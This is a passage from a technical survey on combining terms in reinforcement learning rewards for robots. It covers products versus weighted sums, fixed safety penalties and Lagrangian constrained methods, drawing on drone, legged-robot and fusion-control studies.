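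Mysore and colleagues use the geometric mean, which avoids the problem that a product of scores below 1 shrinks as more scores are multiplied. Ten scores of 0.9 have a product of 0.35 but a geometric mean of 0.9. They also add a small constant ε to each score so that a single zero does not hide differences in the others.

This constant sets a lower bound on each score, and taking the root raises the reward an agent can earn despite failing a requirement. In a hypothetical case with three scores and ε = 0.001, an agent that fails one requirement completely and meets the other two perfectly earns the cube root of 0.001, which is 0.1, instead of the 0.001 it would earn from the product alone. A designer who wants any single failure to act as a veto has to account for the root when choosing ε.

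The drone's reward is a geometric mean of three scores. One measures how closely the drone follows the pilot's commands. The other two measure smooth motor signals and moderate thrust, and each is itself a geometric mean over the four motors. The tracking score therefore has an exponent of 1/3, and each of the eight motor scores has an exponent of 1/12. If Mysore and colleagues had put all nine scores into one geometric mean, tracking would have had an exponent of only 1/9, and the motor scores would have outweighed it because there are more of them.

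The Hamacher product is another t-norm. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) uses it in many of its 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. It has an advantage over the ordinary product when both scores are close to zero. If both are 0.01, raising one of them to 0.02 adds 0.0001 to the ordinary product and 0.0017 to the Hamacher product, about 17 times as much. An agent that starts out bad at everything therefore gets a stronger signal. However, while one score is bad, good scores matter even less than they do with the ordinary product, as the table shows.

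Two Meta-World tasks show how multiplying scores differs from adding them. For opening a window, the reward is 10 times the Hamacher product of a score for the window's position and a score for how close the hand is to the handle. The position score starts at about 0.1, so holding the handle without moving the window earns about 1 out of 10. For opening a drawer, Yu and colleagues add the two scores and multiply by 5, so holding the handle alone earns at least 5. They say they generally use sums for simple tasks and Hamacher products for harder ones. A sum rewards the arm for finding the handle, which may be what an untrained agent needs, but it also gives a fairly high reward for stopping there.

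The smooth minimum comes from nuclear fusion research. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to control the magnets of DIII-D, an experimental reactor in San Diego that confines hot plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field. The reward uses three scores, for the plasma's outline, the position of its centre and the position of its X-point, where the magnetic boundary crosses itself. Each score is 1 at zero error and 0.1 at an error of 8 cm. The researchers combine the scores with a "smooth maximum" whose parameter is −5, and the negative sign makes it a smooth minimum.

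This concentrates the reward on the weakest score. In tests on the real reactor, the later controllers typically kept the outline within about 1.2 cm of the target and the centre within 0.7 cm, but the X-point was about 4 cm off vertically. Errors of that size give scores of roughly 0.78, 0.87 and 0.37. With the formula in the table, the most common one for a smooth maximum, the X-point would carry more than 80% of the weight. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the remaining error mainly to differences between the simulator and the reactor, so the error is not much evidence against the rule.

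With that formula, however, raising one of the 0.9 scores to 1.0 slightly lowers the result, because a score's weight shrinks as the score improves and the average shifts towards the 0.1. Raising any score that is more than 0.2 above the combined result has the same effect, so an agent could gain a little by doing worse on something it already does well. With the product, the minimum and the Hamacher product, raising a score never lowers the result.

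### A root can change which policy is best

Taking a root of the product preserves the order of rewards within one step, since a higher product always has a higher root. But the return adds up rewards over many steps, and taking the root at each step can change which total is larger.

In an invented example with two factors, a steady policy earns a product of 0.5 on every step, and an erratic policy earns a product that alternates between 1 and 0.04. The geometric mean of two factors is the square root of their product.

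| Policy | Average product | Average square root |
|---|---|---|
| Steady: 0.5 on every step | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Erratic: 1, then 0.04, and so on | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The erratic policy scores higher than the steady one on the raw product, but clearly lower after the square root. The root raises the steady policy's 0.5 by 0.21, while it raises the erratic policy's 0.04 by 0.16 and leaves its 1 unchanged. In general, a root favours consistency over a mixture of excellent and terrible steps. The same reversal can occur between a policy with a predictable result and one that depends on luck.

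If a score of 0.04 means that the robot is about to fall, most designers would prefer the steady policy, which the root favours. But some good behaviour is uneven. A robot that has to lean far over on every second stride to cross a gap would rank below one that shuffles along with a mediocre score. Mysore and colleagues take the root to preserve the scale of the rewards, but anyone who copies it for that reason also gets the preference for consistency. Multiplying the product by a constant would enlarge the numbers without changing how policies rank, though it would not increase the relative differences between them.

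### Walking first and reaching second

The simulated lunar robot has to walk to a target before its arm can reach it. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues get this sequence without programming walking and reaching as separate phases. They multiply the score for the gripper's position by a score for its orientation and by the capped score for how close the body is to the target.

The paper says that the body's score provides almost all of the slope far from the target because the gripper's score is so small there. Its settings suggest a somewhat different explanation. At long range, both scores are exponentials with a width of 0.5 m, so moving 10 cm closer raises either one by 22%.

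Suppose the body and the gripper are both 2 m from the target. Stretching the arm 10 cm towards it improves only the gripper's position score, so the reward rises by 22%. Walking 10 cm carries the gripper along and improves both scores, so the reward rises by 49%. The arm also soon reaches its full length, and then only walking helps. Once the body is within 0.3 m, its score has reached the cap, so moving the legs or the arm raises the reward only if it brings the gripper closer to the desired position and orientation.

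The saturating factor produces the sequence, but the slope at the start is very small. With the body and gripper both 2.5 m away, the two distance scores multiply to 0.00008, or 0.0004 after applying the task's weight of 5, and the orientation score reduces this further. The robot can get up to 1.15 from separate terms for low power use and smooth movement, and it can easily get nearly all of that by standing still.

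Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid this problem by starting training with targets at most 30 cm ahead of the robot and gradually extending the distance to 2.5 m. The robot therefore first learns to reach where all the factors are reasonably high. None of their comparisons omits this schedule, so it is unclear whether the product alone would have been enough. The humanoid tasks have a similar advantage because their episodes begin with the robot already standing.

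Stability is a small added term rather than a factor, so a robot in a precarious stance can still receive the full reward for its gripper. Multiplying by stability would have reduced that reward when stability was low, but it would also have further weakened the already weak signal at long range.

### Why the terms have to be positive

A factor below 1 lowers the reward only if the value it multiplies is positive. In a hypothetical example, a robot earns 1 for progress and loses 3 for energy use, for a total of −2. If a collision multiplies the total by 0.1, the robot gets −0.2, which is a higher reward than it would get without colliding.

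Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues faced this issue because they enforce safety limits by multiplying the whole reward by a factor that drops below 1 when the robot breaks a limit. They therefore replaced every penalty with a positive score for the opposite behaviour. For example, the score for the legs' power use is exp(−P/450), where P is the power in watts. This score is 1 at zero power and falls as power use rises.

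Part of the argument against penalties is that the factor shrinks them during a violation, along with every other term. That is correct, but the factor shrinks a positive reward for saving power just as much, so a robot that is already breaking a limit has less incentive to save power under either version. The positive version does guarantee that breaking a limit can never raise the reward on that step.

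A designer who starts from a sum of penalties has to make the same change before adding a safety factor. The RAI Institute's cart-pole reward, for example, consists only of penalties, so multiplying it by 0.1 whenever the cart hits the end of the track would remove 90% of the penalty on those steps.

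## What controllers learn under sums and under products

A product limits how far one requirement can make up for another, but a learning algorithm may not find the policy that scores highest. Few researchers have trained agents with both sums and products to compare them. Mysore and colleagues did so on four simulated tasks, after a less controlled comparison on their racing drone.

### A racing drone before and after

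The drone's controller receives the pilot's commanded rotation speeds and sets the power of four motors about 730 times a second. Neuroflight, an earlier system from the same research group, trained this controller on a sum of five terms.

| What the term scores | Weight |
|---|---|
| Fall in tracking error since the last step | 1 |
| Largest change in any motor's signal | −100 |
| Low motor power while the error is within a threshold | 1,000 |
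| Motor commands above the maximum | −1,000,000,000 |
| Motors at zero while the pilot asks for rotation | −1,000,000,000 |

Under these weights, the penalty for commanding one motor 1% above its maximum was 10 million, 100,000 times the penalty for the worst possible jerk. The agent had to eliminate such commands before smoothness could noticeably affect its return. Neuroflight's controllers flew well in the simulator, but only one of dozens was controllable on the real drone, and that one overheated the motors.

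Mysore and colleagues replaced the sum with a geometric mean of scores for tracking, smoothness and thrust. Every controller they trained this way could fly the drone, and training took under 50 minutes instead of nearly nine hours. The table gives the test flight results, including those of a tuned conventional controller.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amperes) |
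|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.01 | 8.07 |
| Neuroflight's best agent | 5.19 | 22.87 |
| Geometric-mean agents | 4.20 ± 1.14 | 5.86 ± 3.10 |

Tracking improved by less than the spread among the new agents. Current fell by much more, which fits the smoother motor signals, whose main oscillation frequency dropped from about 330 to 130 cycles per second.

But Mysore and colleagues changed several other things along with the rule. The old controller received only the tracking error and the latest change in that error. The new one also receives the drone's rotation speed and its own previous motor command. Without the previous command, it is hard to keep the next one close to it. In training, Neuroflight's simulated pilot commanded one fixed rotation speed for a few seconds and then returned to zero, while the new one varies its commands continuously, as a human pilot does.

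The terms themselves also changed. The new thrust score is highest at 34% power, the average the drone needs to hover, so it might have reduced the current even if the terms had been added. Mysore and colleagues credit the product with most of the improvement in consistency, but they did not train a drone controller that differed only in how the reward combined the terms. The flights show that the new controller, with all its changes, worked better than its predecessor.

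### Four tasks, with every agent scored both ways

The simulated tasks come closer to isolating the effect of the rule. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner, Ant a four-legged walker, Acrobot a two-link arm that has to swing upright, and Pendulum a single pole. For each task, Mysore and colleagues trained some agents on a sum and others on a product, using three standard learning algorithms, DDPG, PPO and SAC. They scored every agent under both rewards. The ± figures are standard deviations across training runs.

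| Task and algorithm | Sum score, trained on sum | Sum score, trained on product | Product score, trained on sum | Product score, trained on product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, DDPG | 2,273 ± 195 | 1,659 ± 161 | 656 ± 40 | 696 ± 23 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 1,875 ± 374 | 1,435 ± 220 | 602 ± 60 | 644 ± 44 |
| HalfCheetah, SAC | 949 ± 482 | 1,260 ± 186 | 234 ± 217 | 606 ± 67 |
| Ant, DDPG | 1,687 ± 285 | 1,543 ± 37 | 766 ± 29 | 785 ± 3 |
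| Ant, PPO | 362 ± 606 | 198 ± 31 | 303 ± 302 | 563 ± 26 |
| Ant, SAC | 1,300 ± 226 | −138 ± 39 | 743 ± 39 | 197 ± 6 |
| Acrobot, DDPG | 463 ± 65 | 649 ± 97 | 36 ± 33 | 154 ± 31 |
| Acrobot, PPO | 462 ± 53 | 514 ± 44 | 22 ± 8 | 101 ± 18 |
| Acrobot, SAC | 513 ± 47 | 736 ± 20 | 31 ± 2 | 180 ± 5 |
| Pendulum, DDPG | 298 ± 26 | 349 ± 12 | 69 ± 16 | 100 ± 5 |
| Pendulum, PPO | 287 ± 19 | 312 ± 2 | 76 ± 7 | 76 ± 1 |
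| Pendulum, SAC | 416 ± 6 | 405 ± 7 | 120 ± 1 | 116 ± 2 |

The product-trained agents varied less in 19 of the 24 comparisons. Dividing each spread by the size of its average score also gives 19, but not the same 19 comparisons. The count somewhat overstates the evidence because the 24 comparisons cover only 12 pairs of training conditions, each scored under two rules.

On HalfCheetah, the sum-trained DDPG and PPO agents scored over 30% higher on the sum than the product-trained agents and about 6% lower on the product. Mysore and colleagues found that the sum-trained agents ran further by pushing more joints to their limits and using more power. Under a sum, this raises the total reward as long as it adds enough distance. The sum-trained agents are better for a designer who needs distance, but the product-trained agents would probably cause less wear on a real robot's gearbox.

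In the Ant results for PPO, the sum-trained agents averaged 362, but their scores varied widely. Two-thirds of them got stuck in bad behaviour early on, so the average combines failures and successes. The product-trained agents all ended up close to 198. The sum might be preferable here for someone who can do many runs and keep the best, but anyone limited to a single run would have reason to prefer the product.

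With SAC, the product-trained Ant agents failed consistently enough to count towards the 19. Mysore and colleagues found that SAC also failed when the reward was only the progress score, rescaled for use in a product. Multiplication was therefore not the cause. Still, a designer who switches from a sum to a product has to rescale the terms and may lose a usable signal by doing so.

On Pendulum, all the agents learned to balance the pole. Some of the agents trained with sums ignored the terms for slow movement and low torque, while those trained with products always satisfied them. The average scores barely reflect this difference, and with SAC the agents trained with sums score slightly higher on both measures.

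Acrobot is the cleanest test because it is the only task where both rewards used identical terms without tuned weights. The product-trained agents did better in all six comparisons, including the three scored by the sum. The sum-trained agents could therefore have earned more of their own reward by behaving like the product-trained ones, but training on the sum left the algorithms stuck. Under the sum, a motionless, hanging arm earns half the available reward, with full marks for low speed in both links and none for height. The agents may have stopped there, although Mysore and colleagues do not describe their behaviour.

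### Multiplying long-run values

The same group later moved the multiplication from the reward into the learning algorithm. DDPG contains a critic, a neural network that estimates the return an action will lead to, and it adjusts the policy to raise that estimate. Engineers often subtract penalties for jerky output from the estimate. El Mabsout, Mysore and colleagues (2023), in *Anchored Learning for On-the-Fly Adaptation*, multiplied instead, taking the fourth root of

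critic's estimate × smoothness over time × smoothness across similar states × moderate output

The last three factors have the form w/(w + L), where L is the penalty and w is a threshold. Each is 1 when there is no penalty and 0.5 when L equals w.

Six simulated drone controllers were trained with a product and six with a weighted sum. Results with the sum varied a lot, even after an extensive search for good weights, including those in the reward. The controllers trained with the product learned faster and varied much less. Their tracking error, motor acceleration and motor power were as good or better. A likely reason is that the critic's estimate grows during training, so a penalty with a fixed weight matters a great deal at first and less later. In a product, a 10% loss of smoothness always cancels about a 10% gain in the estimate.

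This is a fairer test than the drone flights because the sum was seriously tuned and the outcomes are physical quantities, but it does not test a product of scores at each step. El Mabsout and colleagues also report a much wider gap on a task that required only accurate tracking, where their algorithm scored 0.89 and ordinary DDPG scored 0.38. Ordinary DDPG appears to have had no smoothness terms, so that gap reflects the added terms as well as the multiplication.

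El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, went further and gave each requirement its own long-run value between 0 and 1. They combine the values with a power mean, which for two values is

((aᵖ + bᵖ)/2)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls it passes through the geometric mean at p = 0 and approaches the minimum. Lower settings give a stronger guarantee about the weaker value. If the combined value is 0.5, one requirement may be at 0 under the ordinary average, but neither can be below 0.25 under the geometric mean or below 0.38 with p = −2. (The paper gives 0.38 as the guarantee for a combined value of 0.9, but its formula gives 0.83 in that case.)

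Combining long-run values is more lenient than combining scores at each step. A robot might alternate between steps that are fast but unstable and steps that are stable but motionless. Multiplying the scores at each step gives a reward of 0, while multiplying the two long-run averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The leniency helps when a task requires a brief sacrifice, but it is a drawback when the robot must never be fast and unstable at once.

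El Mabsout and colleagues trained ten agents with this logic and ten without it for 48,000 steps on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The agents with the logic averaged 2,289 on Hopper's original reward, which is a sum, and those without it averaged 750. Many of the agents without it earned about 1,000 by standing still, because the original reward adds 1 for every step the robot stays up.

Part of the improvement may come from the new goal term, which requires every limb to move forwards, whereas the original scores only the robot's overall speed. The result also comes from early in training, and El Mabsout and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm reaches lower final performance.

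### Why a sum can settle on doing nothing

The motionless Hopper is an example of a common failure. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, studied it with rewards of the form

reward = (1 − w) × task term + w × behaviour term

For a robot arm, the behaviour term penalises large, abrupt or jerky movements and is zero if the arm stays still.

These invented scores illustrate two ways such a reward can fail. An untrained, flailing arm scores 0.05 on the task and −2 on behaviour, a skilled arm scores 0.8 and −0.5, and a motionless arm scores 0 on both.

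| Weight w | Flailing | Motionless | Skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.46 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | −1.49 | 0 | −0.18 |

With w = 0.25, the skilled arm earns the most reward, but the agent starts out flailing, and its quickest improvement is to stop moving. Once it stops, it no longer touches the object, so it cannot discover the skill. With w = 0.75, staying still earns the most reward of the three behaviors, so even a perfect learning algorithm would choose it.

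Freitag and colleagues address the first failure with a reward curriculum, a schedule that changes the reward during training. The agent first trains on the task term alone. When its task score stops improving, w rises to its target value over 200,000 steps. The algorithm stores both terms for every past step, so it can recompute old rewards with the current weight and keep learning from earlier experience.

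On four ManiSkill tasks with a robot arm, the curriculum raised the success rate at w = 0.25 from 62.1% to 97.6%. At w = 0.75, success fell to nearly zero with or without the curriculum. The agents trained with the curriculum had first learned the tasks, then lost the skill as the weight rose, which suggests that the full reward no longer favoured doing the task. For a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal, Freitag and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the reward for arrival outside the weighting, so that raising w could not shrink it.

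The curriculum helps most when the agent can learn the task but the behaviour term discourages the exploration it needs. In DeepMind's finger-spin task, where a simulated finger has to keep an object turning, the curriculum raised SAC's average reward from 0.44 to 0.83. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier version of the method on 15 DeepMind tasks with a penalty on large actions. It hardly helped with balancing a pole on a cart, because small pushes are already the best way to do it. It did not help at all on tasks that the agent could not learn even without the penalty.

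The two studies support different explanations of why the method works. In the 2024 study, resetting the neural networks at the switch badly hurt performance, so the benefit seemed to come from the skill they had already acquired. In the 2026 study, networks reset at the switch recovered and eventually did about as well, though this test used only two runs per condition. The later version raises the penalty's weight slowly, which may give a reset network time to relearn the task before the penalty becomes strong.

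The curriculum ends with the same weighted sum, so it improves the chance of finding the best policy without changing which policy is best. Replacing the sum with a product does change which policy is best. Neither helps if the training data cover too few situations. *Anchored Learning* describes a drone that practises only hovering, so its tracking score is always close to 1. Only the power score is left to improve, and the drone learns to stop steering. A product has the same weakness, because multiplying the power score by a number close to 1 changes little.

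### Recent work on walking robots

Weighted sums remain common for legged and humanoid robots, where direct comparisons with products are hard to find. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), for example, uses a weighted sum for seven different robots.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) shows how sensitive such sums can be to their weights. In tests on a simulated humanoid, researchers varied the weights of several added terms from a tenth to ten times their normal values. At high weights, the robot satisfied the added terms but did worse at its main task. The term for a fixed upright posture hurt performance the most, although any walking robot has to stay upright to be stable.

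Stability terms can also help the robot reach its goal. *MAPL* (2026) trains a legged robot with rewards for velocity, stability and smoothness, which are learned from rankings of pairs of movements. With the velocity reward alone, the robot never learned to walk. With all three rewards, it did nearly twice as well as with the best two, and results varied less between runs. A stability reward helps the robot explore, because a robot that keeps falling cannot practise walking, whereas a penalty on effort makes it explore less. This difference would account for the apparent conflict with the curriculum results.

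Engineers have mostly kept the sum and found other ways to deal with the difficulty of choosing weights. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) uses few terms, so there are fewer weights to set. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes training in two stages with different rewards, and the second stage's reward includes penalties for exceeding the robot's torque and joint limits. The critic can also learn a separate value for each term, which sped up training in *Humanoid Whole-Body Locomotion on Narrow Terrain via Dynamic Balance and Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

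Some of this work does use products. *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025) multiplies one plus a sum of positive terms by a sum of the terms classed as negative. Because of the added one, the terms classed as negative still affect the reward when the positive terms sum to zero.

*CriticHack* (2026) is a controlled test of multiplying a reward by one more factor, on a robot that opens a drawer. One reward was the score from Robometer, a learned model that rates the robot's behavior from images. The other multiplied that score by the output of a second model, a fixed verifier. The researchers trained five policies on each reward and tested them from 512 shared starting points. With Robometer alone, the robot pulled the wrong object open 4.0 mm further on average than before training. With the product, the increase was 1.3 mm, too small to distinguish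 from zero. Task success rose in all five product runs. The experiment supports using a verifier, but it does not show that multiplying the two scores is better than adding them, since no version added them.

### Few runs, tuned weights and reward as the yardstick

The main claim for products is that they make training more consistent, and consistency takes many runs to measure. With six runs per condition and normally distributed results, one standard deviation has to be about 2.7 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With three runs, it has to be more than six times the other. The curriculum studies used three or four runs per condition for their main results, and Mysore and colleagues do not state how many they used on the four tasks. Any single row of their table is therefore weak evidence about spread, although the agreement between tasks strengthens the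 evidence somewhat.

Tuning can bias a comparison in either direction. On HalfCheetah, Ant and Pendulum, other engineers had already adjusted the sums' weights by hand, while the products were new, so the sums probably had an advantage. On the drone, the new reward had the advantage of better observations and more realistic goals.

A comparison at a single weight can also fail to show how much tuning each method needs, which matters to the designer. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) compares a weighted sum with a strict order of priorities for guiding a trained robot along a requested route. At one step size for the adjustments, a weight of 1 worked best, but at a larger step size its success rate fell to 55.6%. The priority rule matched or beat the best weight at every step size without retuning, though its advantage in average success was not statistically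 significant. A study that used only the best weight at each step size would not have shown this difference in tuning.

Total reward is a poor measure for comparing conditions that use different reward functions. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent designed a series of experiments on a four-legged robot. When it raised the two tracking weights by 40%, the total reward rose from about 116 to about 155, largely because of the change in scale. Scoring every agent under both rules, as Mysore and colleagues did, avoids this error but does not show which score better reflects what the designer wants.

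Success rates can also mislead. In the route-following study, the success rate rose again at very large weights because the robot had stopped following the requested route and gone back to its original behaviour. Separate measurements of each requirement, such as the drone's tracking error and current, reveal this kind of failure.

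## Fixed penalties and explicit cost limits

Multiplying the goal and safety terms can cut the reward for an unsafe step to zero, which keeps a high goal score from offsetting the violation within that step. But the return adds up the rewards from all steps, so good steps can still offset a bad one. Suppose a fast policy scores 1.0 on nine steps out of ten and breaks a safety condition on the tenth, which scores 0. Its average of 0.9 ranks it above a careful policy that scores 0.8 on every step and never breaks the condition.

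The probability of staying safe for a whole run is a product over its steps. If each step has an independent 10% chance of being unsafe, the chance of 100 steps without a violation is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2024) shows how to turn this product into the sum that reinforcement learning needs. Taking logarithms, the usual way to do this, fails because the chance of being safe at one step depends on having been safe at all the earlier ones, so it is not a function of the current state.

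One method adds the remaining time to the state and treats every unsafe state as one the agent can never leave. The agent earns 1 at the last step if it is still safe and nothing at any other time, so its expected return equals the probability of a safe run. This reward has no goal term, so a designer who also wants speed still has to decide how to weigh speed against violations.

### A fixed price per violation

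The simplest way to decide is a fixed penalty. The agent receives

reward = r − λc

where r is the goal term, c is the cost (often 1 on a step with a violation and 0 otherwise) and λ is the penalty weight.

In an invented example, a robot has a fast policy with a return of 10 and a cost of 4 per episode, and a slow policy with a return of 4 and no cost. The designer will accept an average cost of up to 2. The robot could choose between the policies by tossing a fair coin before each episode, which would give an average cost of 2 and an average return of 7, the highest of any mixture within the limit.

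| Penalty weight λ | Fast | Even mix | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The fast policy scores highest when λ is below 1.5, and the slow policy scores highest when it is above 1.5. At exactly 1.5, every mixture of the two ties, so the agent has no reason to choose the even mixture. Tuning λ more finely cannot help, because the even mixture's score always lies between the scores of the fast and slow policies.

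A third policy would remove the jump if its return were high enough. A jogging policy with a return of 8 and a cost of 2 would score highest for every λ between 1 and 2. If its return were 6 instead, it would not score highest for any λ, although it would still be the best allowed policy for a robot that cannot choose between policies at random.

Experiments show similar jumps. In the Ant-Circle task, a four-legged robot has to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports that robots trained with a penalty of 1 ignored the zone and accumulated very large costs, while those trained with a penalty of 5 never learned to earn any reward.

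The right weight also depends on the task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000. The largest weight that kept the return above 75% of its unpenalized level was 1 in a grid world, 10 for a simulated car and for HalfCheetah, and 30 for Ant. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) reports a comparison on five simulated robots in which no single weight suited them all.

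Finding suitable penalty weights is much harder when there are several requirements. Roy trained agents to reach a goal in a video-game arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy 99% of the time. He tried every combination of seven weights per penalty, ranging from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

| Requirements | Training runs | Agents that met them and reached the goal well |
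|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Each combination appears to have had only one training run, so some of the failures may be due to bad luck. The results also do not show whether the weights favoured the wrong behaviour or the algorithm failed to find the right one. The practical result for an engineer is much the same, since none of the 343 runs produced anything usable.

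### Stating the limit and learning the price

The alternative is to state the acceptable cost and let the training process find the price. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of that name. An ordinary Markov decision process is the usual set-up of states, actions and rewards. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit d. The task is to

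maximise the expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ d for each cost function.

An ordinary Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. With constraints, the best policy may have to choose actions at random, as the coin-tossing robot does.

Most algorithms for this problem use a Lagrangian, which combines the return and the cost in one formula:

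L = expected return − λ × (expected cost − d)

Here λ is called a multiplier, and it changes during training. The agent trains for a while on r − λc, using any standard algorithm. The program then measures the average cost and updates the multiplier:

new λ = λ + η × (measured cost − d), or 0 if that is negative

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier λ changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty weight that rises while the agent is over its cost limit and can fall once the agent is safely under it.

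With η = 0.1, the two-policy robot starts at λ = 0 and runs fast. Its cost is 2 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.2 per update and reaches 1.6 after eight updates. The robot then switches to the slow policy, which is 2 under the limit, and λ falls to 1.4. From then on the robot alternates between fast and slow. Its average cost is 2 and its average return is 7, the best the limit allows, but at any moment it follows only one of the two policies.

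A designer still has to choose the step size η, but a poor choice does less harm than a poor penalty weight. *Position* (2025) argues that the step size affects how well the algorithm solves the problem, while a penalty weight determines which problem it solves. In one of the paper's deep-learning experiments, no penalty weight in a sweep over six orders of magnitude exactly met the required level of 70%. The closest acceptable weight gave 74% accuracy, while the Lagrangian method reached 84% in a single run.

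### What the zero duality gap gives

For any fixed λ, the highest value of L that any policy can reach is an upper bound on the best allowed return. In the example, this bound is 10 at λ = 0, 8 at λ = 1, 7 at λ = 1.5 and 8 at λ = 2. The lowest bound, 7, equals the best allowed return, so the difference between them, called the duality gap, is zero.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero whenever the rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. This is surprising because constrained reinforcement learning is not a convex problem, and non-convex problems often have a gap.

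The proof describes each policy by the share of discounted time it spends on each combination of state and action. Returns and costs are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are halfway between theirs, so its return and cost are halfway between theirs too. The best return is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, which is enough to close the duality gap. The argument holds approximately for neural networks. If a network can match any policy to within ε in every state, its time shares are off by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the guarantee weakens as the agent looks further ahead.

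By the theorem, the right multiplier gives the best allowed return, but training with that multiplier may not produce the best allowed policy. At λ = 1.5, the two-policy robot earns the same penalized return from running fast all the time, which breaks the limit, as from the even mix.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a more natural case, in which a robot moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it may stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much as possible at the base. Tossing a coin at every move solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time at each of the three places.

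No fixed weights will teach the robot to do this. If a visit to either site is worth less than a visit to the base, the robot returns to the base as often as it can and spends half its time there. If one site is worth more than the base and the other site, the robot stays at that site forever. If all three are worth the same, every policy is equally good.

The 2019 paper presented the theorem as support for Lagrangian algorithms and stated that they converge to the optimal solution. Two years later, the same four researchers showed that these algorithms do not, in general, converge to an optimal policy. They proved instead that the robot's behaviour over time meets the limits and comes close to the best return if the multiplier keeps changing while the robot operates. An engineer who stops training and installs the latest policy loses this guarantee.

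One remedy is to train a single policy that takes the multiplier as an extra input, and to keep updating the multiplier after deployment. In a simulated task with four regions to monitor, all 100 test runs met the required time in each region. This works when a robot can make up for a shortfall later, but it is less useful for falls, because being careful later does not undo the damage from earlier falls.

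The theorem also assumes a known, fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the gap is nonzero when the policy must meet its limit under a range of possible dynamics. Engineers who train in simulation and deploy on a real robot often face this problem.

### Why multipliers oscillate

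Some oscillation comes from the jump between policies, as in the fast-and-slow example, and the delayed response of the multiplier λ makes it worse. Because λ is a running total of past violations, it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the agent is already improving. By the time the cost reaches the limit, λ is too high, and the agent becomes more cautious than necessary until λ comes down again.

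The policy also needs time to respond. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained the two-site robot by gradually updating both the policy and the multiplier, one multiplier passed the switching point at about round 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about round 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in between, which made the swing larger.

Several remedies come from control theory. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) sets λ with a controller whose target is the cost limit. The ordinary update reacts only to the accumulated error. The new controller also reacts to the current error and to how fast the cost is changing, so it can raise λ before a large error accumulates and lower it sooner. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and shows that the two earlier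 updates have the form of special cases of its own update.

Another approach is to replace L with a different objective. For a given policy, L is linear in λ, so the exact best multiplier is either 0 or the largest allowed value, depending on whether the cost is below or above the limit. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses an objective that allows values in between, and its agents kept average cost within the limit in all six settings tested.

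Oscillation remains an active research problem, particularly for methods that learn a separate multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a neural network can generalize from hazards to their surroundings and so penalize safe states.

If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier does not converge. Roy showed this by forbidding an agent to touch the ground for the first 7.5 million steps of training. The multiplier grew without bound, the critic's estimates diverged and the agent's performance collapsed. He prevented this by rescaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward always sum to 1.

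### Specifying how often something may happen

Roy's main proposal is to make every cost an indicator that equals 1 on steps where a given behaviour occurs and 0 on all other steps. The limit is then the maximum share of steps on which the behaviour may occur. A designer can set a limit such as "in lava on at most 1% of steps" without knowing how the main reward is scaled, but would need to know this to choose a penalty weight.

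The agents learned to reach the goal and respect the limit when they had one requirement at a time, but with five at once they respected all five limits and hardly ever reached the goal. They had found a safe but useless behaviour, and nearly every way out of it temporarily broke a limit. A cost limit therefore does not solve the problem of agents that settle on doing nothing.

Roy solved this by adding a requirement that the agent reach the goal in 99% of episodes. While the agent fell short, the multiplier for that requirement grew, which made it worthwhile to break the other limits temporarily. The agent learned even faster when the same multiplier also scaled the main reward, which rewarded partial progress towards the goal. In a larger game world, an agent trained this way for up to 50 million steps completed the task and met all four behavioural requirements.

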